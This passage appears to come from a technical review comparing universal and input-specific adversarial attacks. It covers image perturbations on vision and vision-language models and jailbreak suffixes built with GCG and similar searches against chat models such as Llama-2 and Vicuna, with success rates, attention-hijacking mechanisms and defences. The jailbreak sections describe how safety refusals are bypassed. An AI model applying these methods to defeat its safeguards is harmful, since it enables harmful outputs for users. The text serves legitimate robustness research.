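Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried to defend VGG-F by training it further on images, half of the time adding a universal perturbation from a pool of ten. A newly built perturbation then fooled the network on 76.2% of images, down from 93.7%, and repeating the procedure brought no further improvement. Mummadi and colleagues suspected that such defences fall short because the network can overfit to the fixed pool.

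They built on adversarial training instead, in which the developer makes a new attack on the network at every training step and trains it on the perturbed images. Their version, shared adversarial training, applies one perturbation to each group of s images, whereas the standard version gives each image its own. It takes as much computation as the standard version. Each pass through the CIFAR-10 training data took 189 seconds, compared with 3,118 seconds for the 2016 defence.

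The measure used to compare defences is the smallest ℓ∞ budget at which an attack makes the network misclassify a given share of images. A binary search finds this budget, starting with the range from 0 to 255. Each round runs projected gradient descent with the budget at the middle of the current range. If the attack reaches the required error rate, the search continues in the lower half, and otherwise in the upper half. Ten rounds narrow the range to about a quarter of one brightness step. The reported value is the smallest budget that worked.

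The result is an upper bound, because a better attack might succeed with a smaller perturbation. A single unlucky run can also send the search into the wrong half of the range, and the search cannot recover. The CIFAR-10 results show signs of this noise. Three networks that had standard adversarial training with budgets of 18, 22 and 26, and otherwise identical settings, needed universal perturbations of 55.8, 93.3 and 63.8. Separately trained networks differ, but noise in the search probably explains part of the rise to 93.3 and the fall back to 63.8.

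For image classifiers, Mummadi and colleagues measured only the universal budget, at an error rate of 75%:

| Dataset | Training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Universal budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 93.3% | 14.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Shared, s = 64 | 93.4% | 22.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Shared, s = 64 | 89.9% | 44.1 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Ordinary | 77.6% | 8.4 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Shared, s = 32 | 77.4% | 14.9 |
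| ImageNet, 200 classes | Shared, s = 32 | 72.7% | 25.6 |

A defender who gives up about 3 to 5 points of accuracy can thus force a universal attacker to triple the budget, which makes the perturbation plainly visible. Standard adversarial training also worked surprisingly well, given that it does not train on shared perturbations. On CIFAR-10, the budget a universal attacker needed against it was only about 5 steps lower than against shared training at the same accuracy. On ImageNet, the two methods were nearly equal at around 75% accuracy.

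### Both budgets on street scenes

The direct comparison comes from Cityscapes, a collection of photographs taken from cars in German cities. The network labeled every pixel as road, building, pedestrian and so on. The attacker tried to make it output the labels of one specific other street scene, regardless of the photograph. Mummadi and colleagues counted the attack as successful if, on average, at least 95% of the pixels got the target scene's label.

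They compared an undefended network with two defended ones, which performed about equally well on ordinary photographs:

| Training | Input-specific budget | Universal budget | Budget ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | about 2.8 | 19.9 | about 7 |
| Standard adversarial | 11 | 62.5 | 5.7 |
| Shared adversarial, s = 5 | 5.9 | 111.7 | 18.9 |

The 2.8 follows from the paper's remark that standard adversarial training raised the input-specific budget by a factor of 4, to 11. Standard training raised the universal budget by a similar factor, so the ratio between the two hardly changed. Shared training multiplied the universal budget by more than 5 but only about doubled the input-specific one. A defence can therefore greatly widen the gap between universal and input-specific attacks, and a budget ratio applies only to a particular network and the way it was trained.

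Every budget in this table is an upper bound, so the ratio of two budgets could be too high or too low. The universal searches are probably further from their optimum because one perturbation has to work on many images, which would make the true ratios smaller. The two defended networks could have the same true ratio only if the errors combined to a factor of 3.3, which seems unlikely unless one of the searches performed very badly.

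The experiment was also small, with one target scene and 16 test photographs. The input-specific figure is an average of the budgets for separate images, while the universal figure is one budget for all of them. Mummadi and colleagues trained the shared version with perturbations of size 30 and the standard version with size 8, because these settings gave similar performance on ordinary photographs. Part of the difference between 5.7 and 18.9 may therefore come from the larger training budget rather than from sharing.

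A perturbation of 111.7 covers almost half of the brightness scale. It is so obvious that the universal attack effectively failed against the network with shared training. If the attacker only wanted to cause errors, with no target scene, a universal perturbation of 8.5 was enough on the undefended network, 25 after standard training and 47.8 after shared training. The paper doesn't give input-specific budgets for this easier goal.

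### Erasing and adding

Mummadi and colleagues attribute the gap to what each kind of perturbation can do to a photograph. In their example, an input-specific perturbation adds pieces of the target scene, such as vegetation, and also weakens real features, such as the edges of windowsills. A universal perturbation can't erase the windowsills because the attacker doesn't know where they will be, so it has to add the target scene strongly enough to overpower the original.

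This would also explain why shared training had such uneven effects. A perturbation shared by several photographs can't erase the details of all of them, so a network trained on such perturbations mostly learns to withstand additions. It remains vulnerable to erasure by an attacker who tailors the perturbation to each input.

The claim is a little too strong as stated, because a universal perturbation could erase anything that appears in the same place in every image. Photographs taken from a car, for example, usually have road at the bottom and sky at the top. The direct evidence for the claim is one pair of perturbations for one photograph. The 2016 study offers some indirect support, because its universal perturbation for GoogLeNet pushed images from many classes toward a few dominant labels, as it would if it added features of those labels.

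In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) compared universal and input-specific attacks at the same budget. The attacks pushed images toward a chosen class on ResNet-18, a small network that sorted ImageNet photographs into ten broad classes. The ℓ2 budget was 6 with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, or about 1,530 on the 0 to 255 scale. Input-specific attacks succeeded on every example, while universal ones succeeded on only a fraction, which varied by perturbation. The input-specific search took just ten steps with no restarts, while the universal search made up to 100 passes through its images, so a lack of search effort can't explain the universal attacks' lower success rate.

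Two of their findings fit the idea that universal perturbations add features of the target:

- They cut universal perturbations into random squares of 80 by 80 pixels and tested each square alone. The most effective squares were those where a person could recognise the target, such as the head of a bird. Input-specific perturbations had no recognisable parts.
- They shifted perturbations sideways and up or down. Input-specific ones fell to chance level after a shift of more than eight pixels, but universal ones kept some of their effect. A faint bird is still a bird a few pixels to the left, whereas an eraser has to line up with what it erases.

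The shifting test is weaker evidence for the erasing explanation than it seems. Park and colleagues point out that a universal perturbation works on both a photograph and a shifted copy of it, because both are ordinary images. If the network treats shifted images alike, shifting the perturbation should also make little difference. This argument doesn't involve erasing, so the test would probably have come out the same way even if that explanation were wrong.

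Their main experiment is harder to reconcile with a simple version of the account. They perturbed each training image toward a random class and then relabelled it as that class, so a photograph of a dog perturbed toward "bird" was labelled a bird. Because they chose the classes at random, only the perturbations carried information about the new labels. They then trained a fresh network on this dataset and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. The network reached 74.5% accuracy when trained with input-specific perturbations and 23.2% with universal ones, where guessing would give 10%.

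Networks learned more about the target class from input-specific perturbations than from universal ones. One would expect the opposite if input-specific perturbations used much of their budget to erase features of the image and universal ones used all of theirs to add the target. Input-specific perturbations evidently add a great deal of information about the target class too, in patterns that networks can use and people can't recognise. Using more distinct universal perturbations raised the accuracy only marginally, so a lack of variety in the dataset isn't the main reason for the difference.

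Park and colleagues repeated the experiment with perturbations shared by different numbers of images, which gives a rare look at the cases between s = 1 and full universality:

| Images sharing a perturbation (s) | Accuracy of the fresh network | Points above guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.5% | 64.5 |
| 2 | 57.1% | 47.1 |
| 4 | 61.3% | 51.3 |
| 8 | 57.4% | 47.4 |
| 16 | 34.3% | 24.3 |
| 32 | 21.8% | 11.8 |
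| 256 | 19.1% | 9.1 |

The table shows that perturbations change in character when even a few images share them, though it isn't a tradeoff curve because it doesn't report attack success rates. Sharing a perturbation between just two images lowers the score by 17 points, and by 32 images most of the learnable information is gone. Recognisable shapes resembling the target appear clearly only from about 64 images onward.

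Splitting the budget between two images doesn't explain the drop in accuracy when they share a perturbation. When Park and colleagues built input-specific perturbations with a budget of 3 instead of 6, the fresh network reached 76.6%, far above the 57.1% for pairs sharing a budget of 6. The split in the theory section's example with orthogonal pushes doesn't explain the drop either, since it would give each image even more than 3 (6/√2, or about 4.2). Park and colleagues suggest that a shared perturbation differs in kind from a weaker input-specific one, because it has to interact with different features in each image. Restricting the group to images of a single class barely helped, with an accuracy of 23.9%.

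The erase-versus-add account is therefore probably right that universal perturbations work mainly by adding features, but incomplete about the advantage of input-specific ones, which can both erase features and add them in ways that suit the particular image. Neither study measured how much erasing and adding each contribute, so the share of a budget ratio of 6 or 19 that comes from erasing is unknown.

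### Current vision and vision-language models

Input-specific attacks remain stronger in most direct comparisons. But studies from 2025 and 2026 tend to report success at a fixed budget, as the 2016 study did, so they don't show whether the budget ratio has changed.

The most detailed comparison comes from Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Vanish into Thin Air*. They attacked SAM2, a model from Meta that outlines an object in an image or video after the user marks it with a point or a box. They measured the overlap between the model's outline and the correct one, which averaged above 76% without an attack, so a lower number means a stronger attack. The universal attack had an ℓ∞ budget of 10 and the input-specific one a budget of 8. Averaged over three versions of the model and three datasets, the overlaps were:

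| Test | Prompts used to build the attack | Universal, budget 10 | Input-specific, budget 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still images | Points | 41.3% | 36.7% |
| Still images | Boxes | 44.8% | 38.4% |
| Video | Points | 41.6% | 39.1% |
| Video | Boxes | 42.6% | 54.9% |

On still images, the input-specific attack was stronger despite its smaller budget, so its lead would probably have been larger at equal budgets. On video, the universal attack did better when Zhou and colleagues built the attacks with box prompts. However, they tested all of the attacks with point prompts, so these input-specific perturbations were fitted to the video but not to the test prompt. Because of this mismatch and the difference in budgets, the result doesn't conflict with the risk inequality.

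Universal perturbations are also weaker against detectors of AI-generated images. In *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (2026), the attacker could change only a band along the edge of each image. A single universal perturbation made a detector accept about 35% of synthetic images as real, and perturbations optimized for each image did better. *One Pic is All it Takes* (2025) found a similar pattern in document search, testing whether one planted image could come up in response to every query. The image always did when the search system used CLIP-L, an older model for matching images and text. With two newer models, it never ranked first, though it sometimes made the top five. The study describes the universal attack as harder than one aimed at specific queries.

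Some universal attacks succeed so often that input-specific attacks could do only a little better. In *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Bai and Huang (2026) attacked models that match photographs with captions. At a budget of 12, with full access to the model, the best universal image perturbations made between 83% and 98% of caption searches fail, depending on the model, so input-specific attacks could improve on that by at most 17 points. Zhang, Bai and Huang say that input-specific attacks are generally more effective, but didn't measure this.

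Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, likewise found a single faint pattern that reduced the accuracy of UNI2-h, a model for analysing tissue samples, to 12.3% on unseen images, about as good as guessing among the nine tissue types. An input-specific attack could lower it by only another 12 points. But the pattern generalised poorly to images from a different collection, where it lowered accuracy by only about 20% across the models they tested.

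Shared and input-specific perturbations can have similar success rates at one budget even if the shared one needs a much larger budget to reach that rate. For example, both might succeed almost always at a budget of 12, while the input-specific one also succeeds almost always at a budget of 1. Only tests at smaller budgets would show the difference.

The success of an attack also depends heavily on the attacker's goal. In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) used universal attacks with a budget of 16 to try to make four open vision-language models include a chosen phrase, such as a web address, in their answers. The attacks changed 66.4% of the answers overall, but none of BLIP-2's and at least 99% of each other model's. Content related to the chosen phrase appeared in only 50 of 6,615 answers, and the phrase itself in two.

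This doesn't measure the effect of universality, because Liu and Lao didn't test input-specific attacks. They also first built a universal image and then used a separate network to turn it into faint noise for ordinary photographs, and they found that this conversion destroyed part of the message. Still, causing any error is much easier than causing a chosen one. On Cityscapes, a universal attack on the undefended network needed a budget of 8.5 to cause any error and 19.9 to cause a chosen one.

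## Experiments on language models: one suffix for many requests

Studies of adversarial suffixes rarely vary the budget. Most fix the suffix at about 20 tokens and compare success rates, so they give a success gap but no budget ratio. Which type of suffix succeeds more often varies by study, and in several, one universal suffix worked on more requests than suffixes made separately for each request. The best-known example is the study that introduced GCG.

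### The 2023 results

Zou and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B, an open chat model trained on ChatGPT's answers. They used requests from AdvBench, a benchmark of 500 harmful requests they designed for the study. For the input-specific attack, they searched for a separate suffix for each of the first 100 requests. For the universal attack, they built one suffix using 25 requests and tested it on 100 others.

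They did all this with GCG and also with AutoPrompt, an older method. In each round, AutoPrompt picks one position in the suffix and tries replacements only there, while GCG tries replacements at every position. The success rates were:

| Model | Search method | Separate suffixes | Universal, on the 25 requests | Universal, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | GCG | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| Vicuna-7B | AutoPrompt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
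| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GCG | 56% | 88% | 84% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | AutoPrompt | 45% | 36% | 35% |

Vicuna was so easy to attack that universal suffixes and suffixes optimized for a single request both worked almost every time. On Llama-2, GCG's universal suffix had a success rate 28 percentage points higher than its single-request suffixes, while AutoPrompt's was 10 points lower. Whether a universal suffix does better therefore depends on the search method as well as the model.

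Both models date from 2023 and are weak by current standards, so the numbers are only of historical interest. The reversal is still worth explaining because later studies found similar reversals.

Luck in the choice of requests probably doesn't explain the 28-point difference, which would be more than four standard errors if both sets of 100 were random samples. But one set was the first 100 requests on the list, not a random sample. The 84% also comes from a single suffix, and another run of the same search might have produced a much better or worse one.

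The held-out requests were also not entirely new. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, counted only 58 distinct behaviours among AdvBench's 500 requests. If all 58 were equally common and the 25 requests used in the search were drawn at random, about 35% of the held-out requests would repeat a behaviour from the search in different words. This overlap may partly explain why the universal suffix lost only 4 points on held-out requests.

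The scoring is a bigger worry. According to Mazeika and colleagues, the AdvBench metric mainly checks for refusal phrases, and it agreed with human judges only about 70% of the time. When they tested it on harmless paragraphs unrelated to the request, it classified only 28% correctly and counted the rest as successful attacks. This kind of error could favour a universal suffix, because one suffix that pushes the model off topic can produce the same false success on many requests, while the errors of 100 separate suffixes are more likely to vary.

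### How a universal search can win

If the scores are accurate, GCG's separate searches must have missed suffixes that existed. The universal suffix worked on 84% of the held-out requests, so the best suffix for each request must work at least that often. Zou and colleagues don't explain why the separate searches fell short, so the explanations below are hypotheses.

The simplest explanation is that the universal search used more information. It scored every candidate on up to 25 requests, so each suffix got up to 25 times as much computation as in a separate search. A candidate may score well on one request by accident, but is less likely to do so on 25.

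Summing the losses may also help the search avoid poor solutions. GCG's loss measures only how likely the reply is to open with agreement, but a model may agree in its first words and then refuse, as Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif observed in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025). A search on one request can settle on a suffix that produces the opening words because of a quirk in that request's wording. Such a suffix lowers the summed loss over 25 requests only a little, so a search on the sum is more likely to favor a suffix that makes the model more compliant in general.

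Adding the requests one at a time could help too. Each stage of the universal search then starts from a suffix that already works on the earlier requests, whereas a separate search for a single request starts without one. Zou and colleagues report that adding requests gradually gave better results than using all of them from the start. This supports the idea only indirectly, because both searches were universal.

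AutoPrompt's results are evidence against any explanation based on summing alone. Zou and colleagues used the same multi-request procedure with AutoPrompt, and on Llama-2 the universal suffix still did worse than the separate ones. Perhaps AutoPrompt rarely finds a replacement that helps many requests at once because it can change only one preselected position per round. A direct test would give each separate search as much computation as the universal search, or start it from the universal suffix.

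### The same requests for every attack

Mazeika and colleagues removed two of the problems with the 2023 comparison. They ran every attack on the same 400 text requests and judged the replies with a classifier they had trained, which agreed with human judges 93% of the time. They also fixed the replies at 512 tokens, because they had found that changing the length could shift success rates under the older metrics by up to 30%.

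They tested three versions of GCG. The per-request version searches for a new suffix for each request. The multi-request version fits one suffix to many requests on the target model. The multi-model version fits one suffix to many requests on four models at once, two from the Llama-2 family and two from the Vicuna family, and then applies it to every target. For comparison, the table also gives the success rate of simply making the request with no suffix:

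| Model | No suffix | Per-request | Multi-request | Multi-model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.8% | 32.5% | 21.2% | 19.7% |
| Llama-2 13B | 2.8% | 30.0% | 11.3% | 16.4% |
| Llama-2 70B | 2.8% | 37.5% | 10.8% | 22.1% |
| Vicuna 7B | 24.3% | 65.5% | 61.5% | 60.8% |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 18.8% | 61.5% | 40.7% | 46.4% |
| Qwen 14B | 16.5% | 62.9% | 54.3% | 38.8% |
| Orca 2 7B | 39.0% | 46.0% | 38.7% | 60.1% |
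| SOLAR 10.7B | 61.3% | 57.5% | 61.6% | 58.9% |
| R2D2 | 14.2% | 5.5% | 4.9% | 0.0% |

Separate suffixes had higher success rates than the multi-request suffix on 18 of the 19 models tested with both attacks, averaging 54.3% against 45.0%. On Llama-2 7B, the model with the large reversal in 2023, separate suffixes did better by 11 points. On the 200 standard requests, which resemble those in AdvBench, the model's success rates were 34.5% with separate suffixes and 20.0% with the multi-request suffix.

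SOLAR is the one exception. It complied with 61.3% of the requests without any attack, 57.5% with separate suffixes and 61.6% with a shared suffix. On a model that refuses so little, a suffix mostly hinders compliance, so the difference between separate and shared suffixes is almost no evidence about the effect of sharing.

The gap varies a lot between models. A shared suffix had a success rate 4 points lower than separate suffixes on Vicuna 7B, but 27 points lower on Llama-2 70B, where separate suffixes worked more than three times as often. Within the Llama-2 family, the shared suffix worked less often on the two larger models than on the smallest one, but separate suffixes did not. Three models are too few to call this a trend.

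A quarter of the 400 requests ask for copyrighted text, and an attack on one of these succeeds only if the model reproduces the text. None of the three versions succeeded on more than 10% of these requests for any of the 19 models, so including the copyright requests makes the gaps between the versions look smaller. On the 200 standard requests, the success rates for Llama-2 70B were 36.0% with separate suffixes and 5.5% with the shared one.

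The multi-request column overstates universality if the search used some of the requests on which the suffix was later scored. But the column also probably averages several shared suffixes, because one suffix tested on 200 requests would give rates in steps of half a point, and the column for standard requests contains values such as 8.7% and 85.2%. An attacker would pick the best suffix, so the gap that matters in practice may be narrower.

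The expected order, with per-request suffixes first, multi-request second and multi-model last, appears on only 10 of the 19 models. We would expect the multi-model suffix to do worst because it has to work on the most models and wasn't fitted to the target alone. But on 8 of the 19, it beat the multi-request suffix that Mazeika and colleagues had fitted to the target itself. Averaged over all 19, the two were almost level, at 45.5% and 45.0%.

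The most striking case is Orca 2 7B, which wasn't one of the four models used to build the multi-model suffix. That suffix still succeeded on 60.1% of requests, compared with 46.0% for suffixes fitted to Orca request by request. The separate searches on Orca must therefore have missed working suffixes for at least 14% of the requests. The suffixes they did find raised the success rate by only 7 points over using no suffix. So this experiment has search failures too, although they are harder to see when only the first two versions are compared.

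Separate searches also take a long time. GCG took about 20 minutes on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor, to make one suffix for a model with 7 billion parameters. At that speed, making 400 separate suffixes for one model takes about 133 hours. Many attackers would accept a loss of 4 points to avoid this, and some would accept a loss of 27.

Mazeika and colleagues trained R2D2, the model in the last row of the table, to resist GCG. During training, they kept a pool of 180 suffixes, each made for one request, and used GCG to update them as the model changed. R2D2 resisted both the shared suffixes and the separate ones. This matches the experiments on images, where training against input-specific perturbations also gave good protection against universal ones.

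R2D2 complied with requests even less often when a suffix was attached, presumably because it had learned to refuse requests containing such strings. But an attack in which another language model rewrites the request still succeeded 60.8% of the time.

### Coverage and universality

A cleaner way to isolate the effect of sharing is to score both kinds of suffix on exactly the requests used to build them. Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models*, did this with a gradient method of their own. They took 50 requests from each of four benchmarks and attacked them with separate 20-token suffixes. They then built one shared suffix for each benchmark and tested it on the same 50 requests. A reply counted as harmful only if two automatic judges agreed. The success rates over all 200 requests were:

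| Model | Separate suffixes | Shared suffixes (s = 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 20.5% | 12.5% |
| Vicuna | 31.5% | 37.5% |
| Falcon | 50.5% | 25.5% |
| Mistral | 60.0% | 52.0% |
| MPT | 45.5% | 30.0% |

Separate suffixes succeeded more often than the shared suffix on four of the five models, by 8 to 25 points. The reversal on Vicuna comes from one lucky shared search on JailbreakBench, which found a suffix that worked on 30 of 50 requests, while the separate searches succeeded on 15. At least 15 of those requests therefore had a working suffix that the separate searches failed to find. On the other three benchmarks together, the separate searches were slightly ahead, with 48 successes to 45. Both columns cover the same requests, so a difference in difficulty can't explain the reversal.

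These success rates also depend heavily on the judges. Biswas and colleagues ran GCG as a baseline on Vicuna, with a separate suffix for each request, and it succeeded on 17 of 50 AdvBench requests, or 34%, compared with 99% in the 2023 study. Stricter judging probably explains a large part of the gap, but the newer study also used a later version of Vicuna and may have run shorter searches.

Universality, in the strict sense, is how well one attack works on requests the attacker hasn't seen. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *REPRO*, use "coverage" for success on the requests used in the search, and they don't call their own shared prompts "universal" because they didn't test them on held-out requests. By this standard, the shared suffixes of Biswas and colleagues have coverage, while the 84% on Llama-2 in 2023 measures universality but overstates it.

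For each of three models, Alotaibi and Ahmed found a different shared prompt that succeeded on all 50 of their AdvBench requests. The searches took 26 rounds on Qwen3-8B, 89 on GPT-4o-mini and 193 on Llama-3.1-8B, and up to 17 hours per model. Their separate searches for individual requests also succeeded every time, so the success gap at s = 50 was zero.

That zero is weaker evidence than it seems. Alotaibi and Ahmed's searches normally continue until the judge accepts an attack, and the same judge also determines the reported success rate, so 100% mostly means that every search eventually finished. They also didn't measure prompt length, and a prompt that covers 50 requests might need to be much longer than a prompt for one.

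Where a study measured both, suffixes succeeded about as often on new requests as on the requests used to build them. GCG's suffix for Llama-2 succeeded on 88% of the 25 requests used to build it and 84% of the held-out ones. On images, by contrast, a perturbation built from 500 photographs fooled GoogLeNet on only about 30% of new ones.

One reason may be that a suffix offers less room for overfitting. Specifying 20 tokens from Llama-2's vocabulary of 32,000 takes about 300 bits, while specifying an integer-valued perturbation of a 224 by 224 colour image, with an ℓ∞ budget of 10, takes about 660,000 bits. Another possible reason is that AdvBench contains repeated behaviours.

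### Suffixes built for a single request

A suffix fitted to one request can also work on many others. Ben-Tov and colleagues used GCG to make 1,200 suffixes, each fitted to one request, for Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google. They then tried each suffix on 741 harmful requests, for a total of nearly 900,000 prompts. An automatic judge graded each reply from 0 to 1, and a grade of at least 0.65 counted as a success.

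Most of the suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. So the same method, with the same settings and amount of computation, can produce a suffix that is nearly useless on other requests or one that works on half of them. A low score doesn't prove that a suffix was tailored to its own request, because some of the 1,200 suffixes may have failed on their own requests too.

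The typical result also depends on the model. In a smaller experiment, suffixes built for one request worked on an average of 11% of requests on Gemma2, 2% on Llama-3.1-8B and 35% on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

Ben-Tov and colleagues then compared ten such suffixes, each built on one request, with a joint suffix built on all ten requests. Building the joint suffix takes about as much computation as building the other ten. They made this comparison three times for each model. On Gemma2, the joint suffix was the most universal every time. At least one single-request suffix was more universal than the joint one in two of the three comparisons on Llama-3.1 and in all three on Qwen2.5. On those two models, about a third of the single-request suffixes were more universal than the joint one.

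This weakens the hypothesis that the universal search succeeded in 2023 because it summed losses over many requests. Summing seems to help on some models and not on others. Ten separate searches also give the attacker ten chances to find a good suffix, and when results vary this much, more attempts may help as much as a better objective. The attacker would still have to test the ten suffixes on other requests to find the best one.

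### Attention to the suffix

Ben-Tov and colleagues examined the models' internal computations to find out why some suffixes are more universal than others. Before a chat model replies, the software inserts a few fixed tokens after the user's message to mark where the message ends and the reply begins. These template tokens receive information from the earlier text through attention, the part of the network that passes information between tokens.

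When Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked attention from the suffix to the template tokens, the few tokens just before the reply, almost all the attacks that had worked failed. Blocking attention from the suffix to other parts of the text had much less effect. They also took 300 pairs of prompts with the same request, one successful and one not, and copied the attention output at the template tokens from the successful prompt into the failed one. Most of the failed attacks then worked. The suffix therefore acts mainly through the template tokens.

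They measured the suffix's influence at the last of these tokens with a dominance score. In each layer, attention adds a vector Y to the token's internal representation, and Y is a sum of contributions Yᵢ from the tokens up to that point. For a group of tokens T, such as the suffix, the score is

D(T) = ⟨ Σ Yᵢ for i in T, Y ⟩ / ‖Y‖²,

where the angle brackets stand for the dot product. The scores of all the tokens add up to 1. If the suffix scores 0.9, then nine tenths of what attention adds, measured along its own direction, comes from the suffix, and the request and everything else have to share the remaining tenth.

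GCG suffixes scored about 1.5 times as high as other text in the same position, including random words, formatting instructions and handwritten jailbreaks. The harmful request's contribution shrank to almost nothing. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this hijacking.

More universal suffixes also had higher dominance scores. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between the two was 0.55 in layer 20 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62). The correlation was highest around that layer and absent in the first and last layers. It held even when dominance was calculated only from attacks that the model had refused, so it isn't just a side effect of successful attacks looking different inside the model.

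The most universal suffixes all had very high dominance, but the overall correlation between dominance and universality is a moderate 0.55. Dominance therefore accounts for only about 30% of the variation in the rankings. Something else must matter too, perhaps what the suffix makes the model represent, not just how strongly. The detailed analysis covers one small model, but the correlation was similar on Qwen2.5.

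If hijacking is the main mechanism, it would explain why using one suffix for many requests can lose so little attack strength. On images, a universal perturbation can't easily erase the features of a photograph, because the attacker doesn't know where they will be. A suffix always sits right before the template tokens, where it can outweigh any request. The request is still in the input, so the model can use it when generating the reply.

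A separate search would then succeed mainly when it happens to find a dominant suffix, and would often fail because it stopped too early. But on Llama-2 70B, shared suffixes did so much worse than separate ones that many requests probably do need their own suffix.

Ben-Tov and colleagues also based a defence on this mechanism. They took the strongest 1% of the attention links from the user's message to the template tokens and reduced them to a tenth of their strength. They tested this on 1,500 prompts with GCG suffixes, chosen so that about 60% of them worked on each undefended model. The defence lowered the success rate to 9% on Gemma2, 16% on Qwen2.5 and 24% on Llama-3.1. Scores on two tests of general ability fell by at most about 2 percentage points.

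The suffixes were built against undefended models, though. An attacker who knew about the defence could search for new suffixes with it switched on, and might do considerably better.

### Searches that stop too early

In the reversal that Liu and colleagues found on Jev in October 2026, universal suffixes flipped 43% of documents and separate ones flipped 32%. These percentages combine nine datasets whose results differed greatly. The universal suffix did better on four and worse on the other five.

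The separate searches did badly on most of the four datasets. On encyclopedia entries, for example, they flipped 5% of documents, while the universal suffix flipped 63%. On short questions, where the separate searches did best, they flipped 65% and the universal suffix flipped 57%. This pattern suggests that weak separate searches caused the reversal.

The query limits fit this explanation. Each separate search could use at most 2,000 queries to the model. Half of the successful searches needed more than 1,380, and the share of flipped documents was still rising at the cutoff. The universal search could test 5,000 candidates on ten documents each, or about 50,000 queries for a single suffix. The 20 separate searches on a dataset could use up to 40,000 queries in total, so the overall effort was similar, but each separate suffix was allowed only a twenty-fifth as many queries as the universal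 one.

The best evidence comes from a test in which Liu and colleagues applied each dataset's universal suffix to the other datasets. Every dataset has its own question, such as whether a news story is about sport or whether a patent is about chemistry. On average, a suffix from another dataset flipped 18% of the documents. The suffix built on full-length research papers was far stronger:

| Documents | Separate suffixes | Dataset's own universal suffix | Suffix built on full papers |
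|---|---|---|---|
| News stories | 30% | 10% | 90–100% |
| Encyclopedia entries | 5% | 63% | 90–100% |
| Paper abstracts | 40% | 10% | 90–100% |
| Patents | 30% | 67% | 90–100% |
| Forum discussions | 55% | 42% | 90–100% |
| Court decisions | 15% | 57% | 45% |

On each of the first five datasets, some suffix of at most 32 tokens flipped nearly every document, but neither the separate searches nor the dataset's own universal search found one nearly as strong. On news stories, the separate searches flipped 30% of documents and the dataset's own universal suffix flipped 10%. Both rates are far below what was possible, so the gap between them is not simply the strength lost by sharing one suffix across documents. Each figure rests on only 20 to 30 documents, but small samples can't explain differences this large.

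Oddly, the strongest suffix came from the longest documents, and it flipped only half of the held-out papers in its own dataset. Perhaps a search on documents whose labels are hard to flip has to find a stronger suffix, which then works easily on ones whose labels are easier to flip, but Liu and colleagues don't test this.

### What a reversal establishes

An input-specific attacker can also use the shared suffix, so the true input-specific success rate is at least as high as the shared suffix's. On Jev, for instance, the true input-specific rate must be at least 90% for news stories, although the separate searches reached only 30%. A shared suffix that outperforms separate searches therefore doesn't show that sharing makes an attack stronger.

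For an attacker with limited computing power, however, the measured rates matter more than the true ones. If separate searches of a few minutes each fail on most documents, and a single longer search finds a suffix that works on half of them, the universal attack is the better choice, even if the attacker never reuses the suffix on later targets. The reversals are real in this sense, and they show that on text, unlike on small images, the difficulty of searching can outweigh the strength lost by sharing one suffix.

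The ordinary gaps call for the same caution. Mazeika and colleagues found an average gap of 9 points between separate and shared suffixes, but the results on Orca 2 show that both searches fell short of the strongest possible suffixes. Better searches could widen the gap or close it. I trust its direction more than its size, since separate suffixes did better on almost every model when the requests and the judge were the same.

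None of these experiments looked for the shortest suffix that reaches a given success rate, so the budget ratio for suffixes is unknown. The success gap could be near zero at 20 tokens and still be large at five.

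## Attacks meant to work on many models

An attacker may want one attack to work on many models as well as many inputs, usually because the target's parameters are secret. The risk inequality still holds with models in place of inputs. At a given budget, the best attack on one model does at least as well on that model as any attack shared with others. How much strength a shared attack loses depends on whether the attacker can search on the models it is meant to work on. An attack can succeed on all its source models, the ones the attacker used to build it, and still fail on every other model.

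### A theorem about all small defenders

Suppose every model in some class has a weakness. Does a single attack then exist that fools them all? Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss answer this for classification tasks in the October 2026 version of *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*

Suppose attack A fools only the first of two models, and attack B fools only the second. An attacker who tosses a coin to choose between them fools each model half of the time, and any other mixture of the two does worse on one of the models. A random choice from several attacks can therefore replace a single attack that works on every model, but with a lower success rate.

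The theorem measures attackers and defenders by size, the number of gates in the circuit that does the computing. A transferable attack is one procedure for generating inputs that meets two conditions against every defender below a certain size:

- The defender labels a large share of the inputs wrongly.
- The defender, who may also flag inputs as suspicious, flags them about as often as natural inputs.

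The second condition replaces a perturbation budget. Without it, an attacker could send inputs that are unlike any natural ones and whose correct labels no small circuit can compute. The inputs must look natural, but they needn't resemble any particular original.

A defence consists of a published model that is accurate on natural inputs and a rule for flagging inputs. Against any attacker below a certain size, either the model labels most attack inputs correctly or the rule flags them at a noticeably different rate from natural inputs.

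The theorem covers every classification task that circuits slightly smaller than √S can learn. For each such task, at least one of these exists:

- an attack of size about S that fools all defenders smaller than about √S
- a defence of size about S that withstands all attackers smaller than about √S

Which of the two exists can change with the length of the inputs.

### The game behind the theorem

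The proof treats the contest between attacker and defender as a zero-sum game. The attacker chooses an input, and the defender answers with a label and a flag. The defender's score is the probability of a correct label plus a term for how well the flag separates attack inputs from natural ones. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the game has a value. The attacker has a random mixture of strategies that keeps every defender's score at or below that value, and the defender has a mixture that guarantees at least that score against every attacker.

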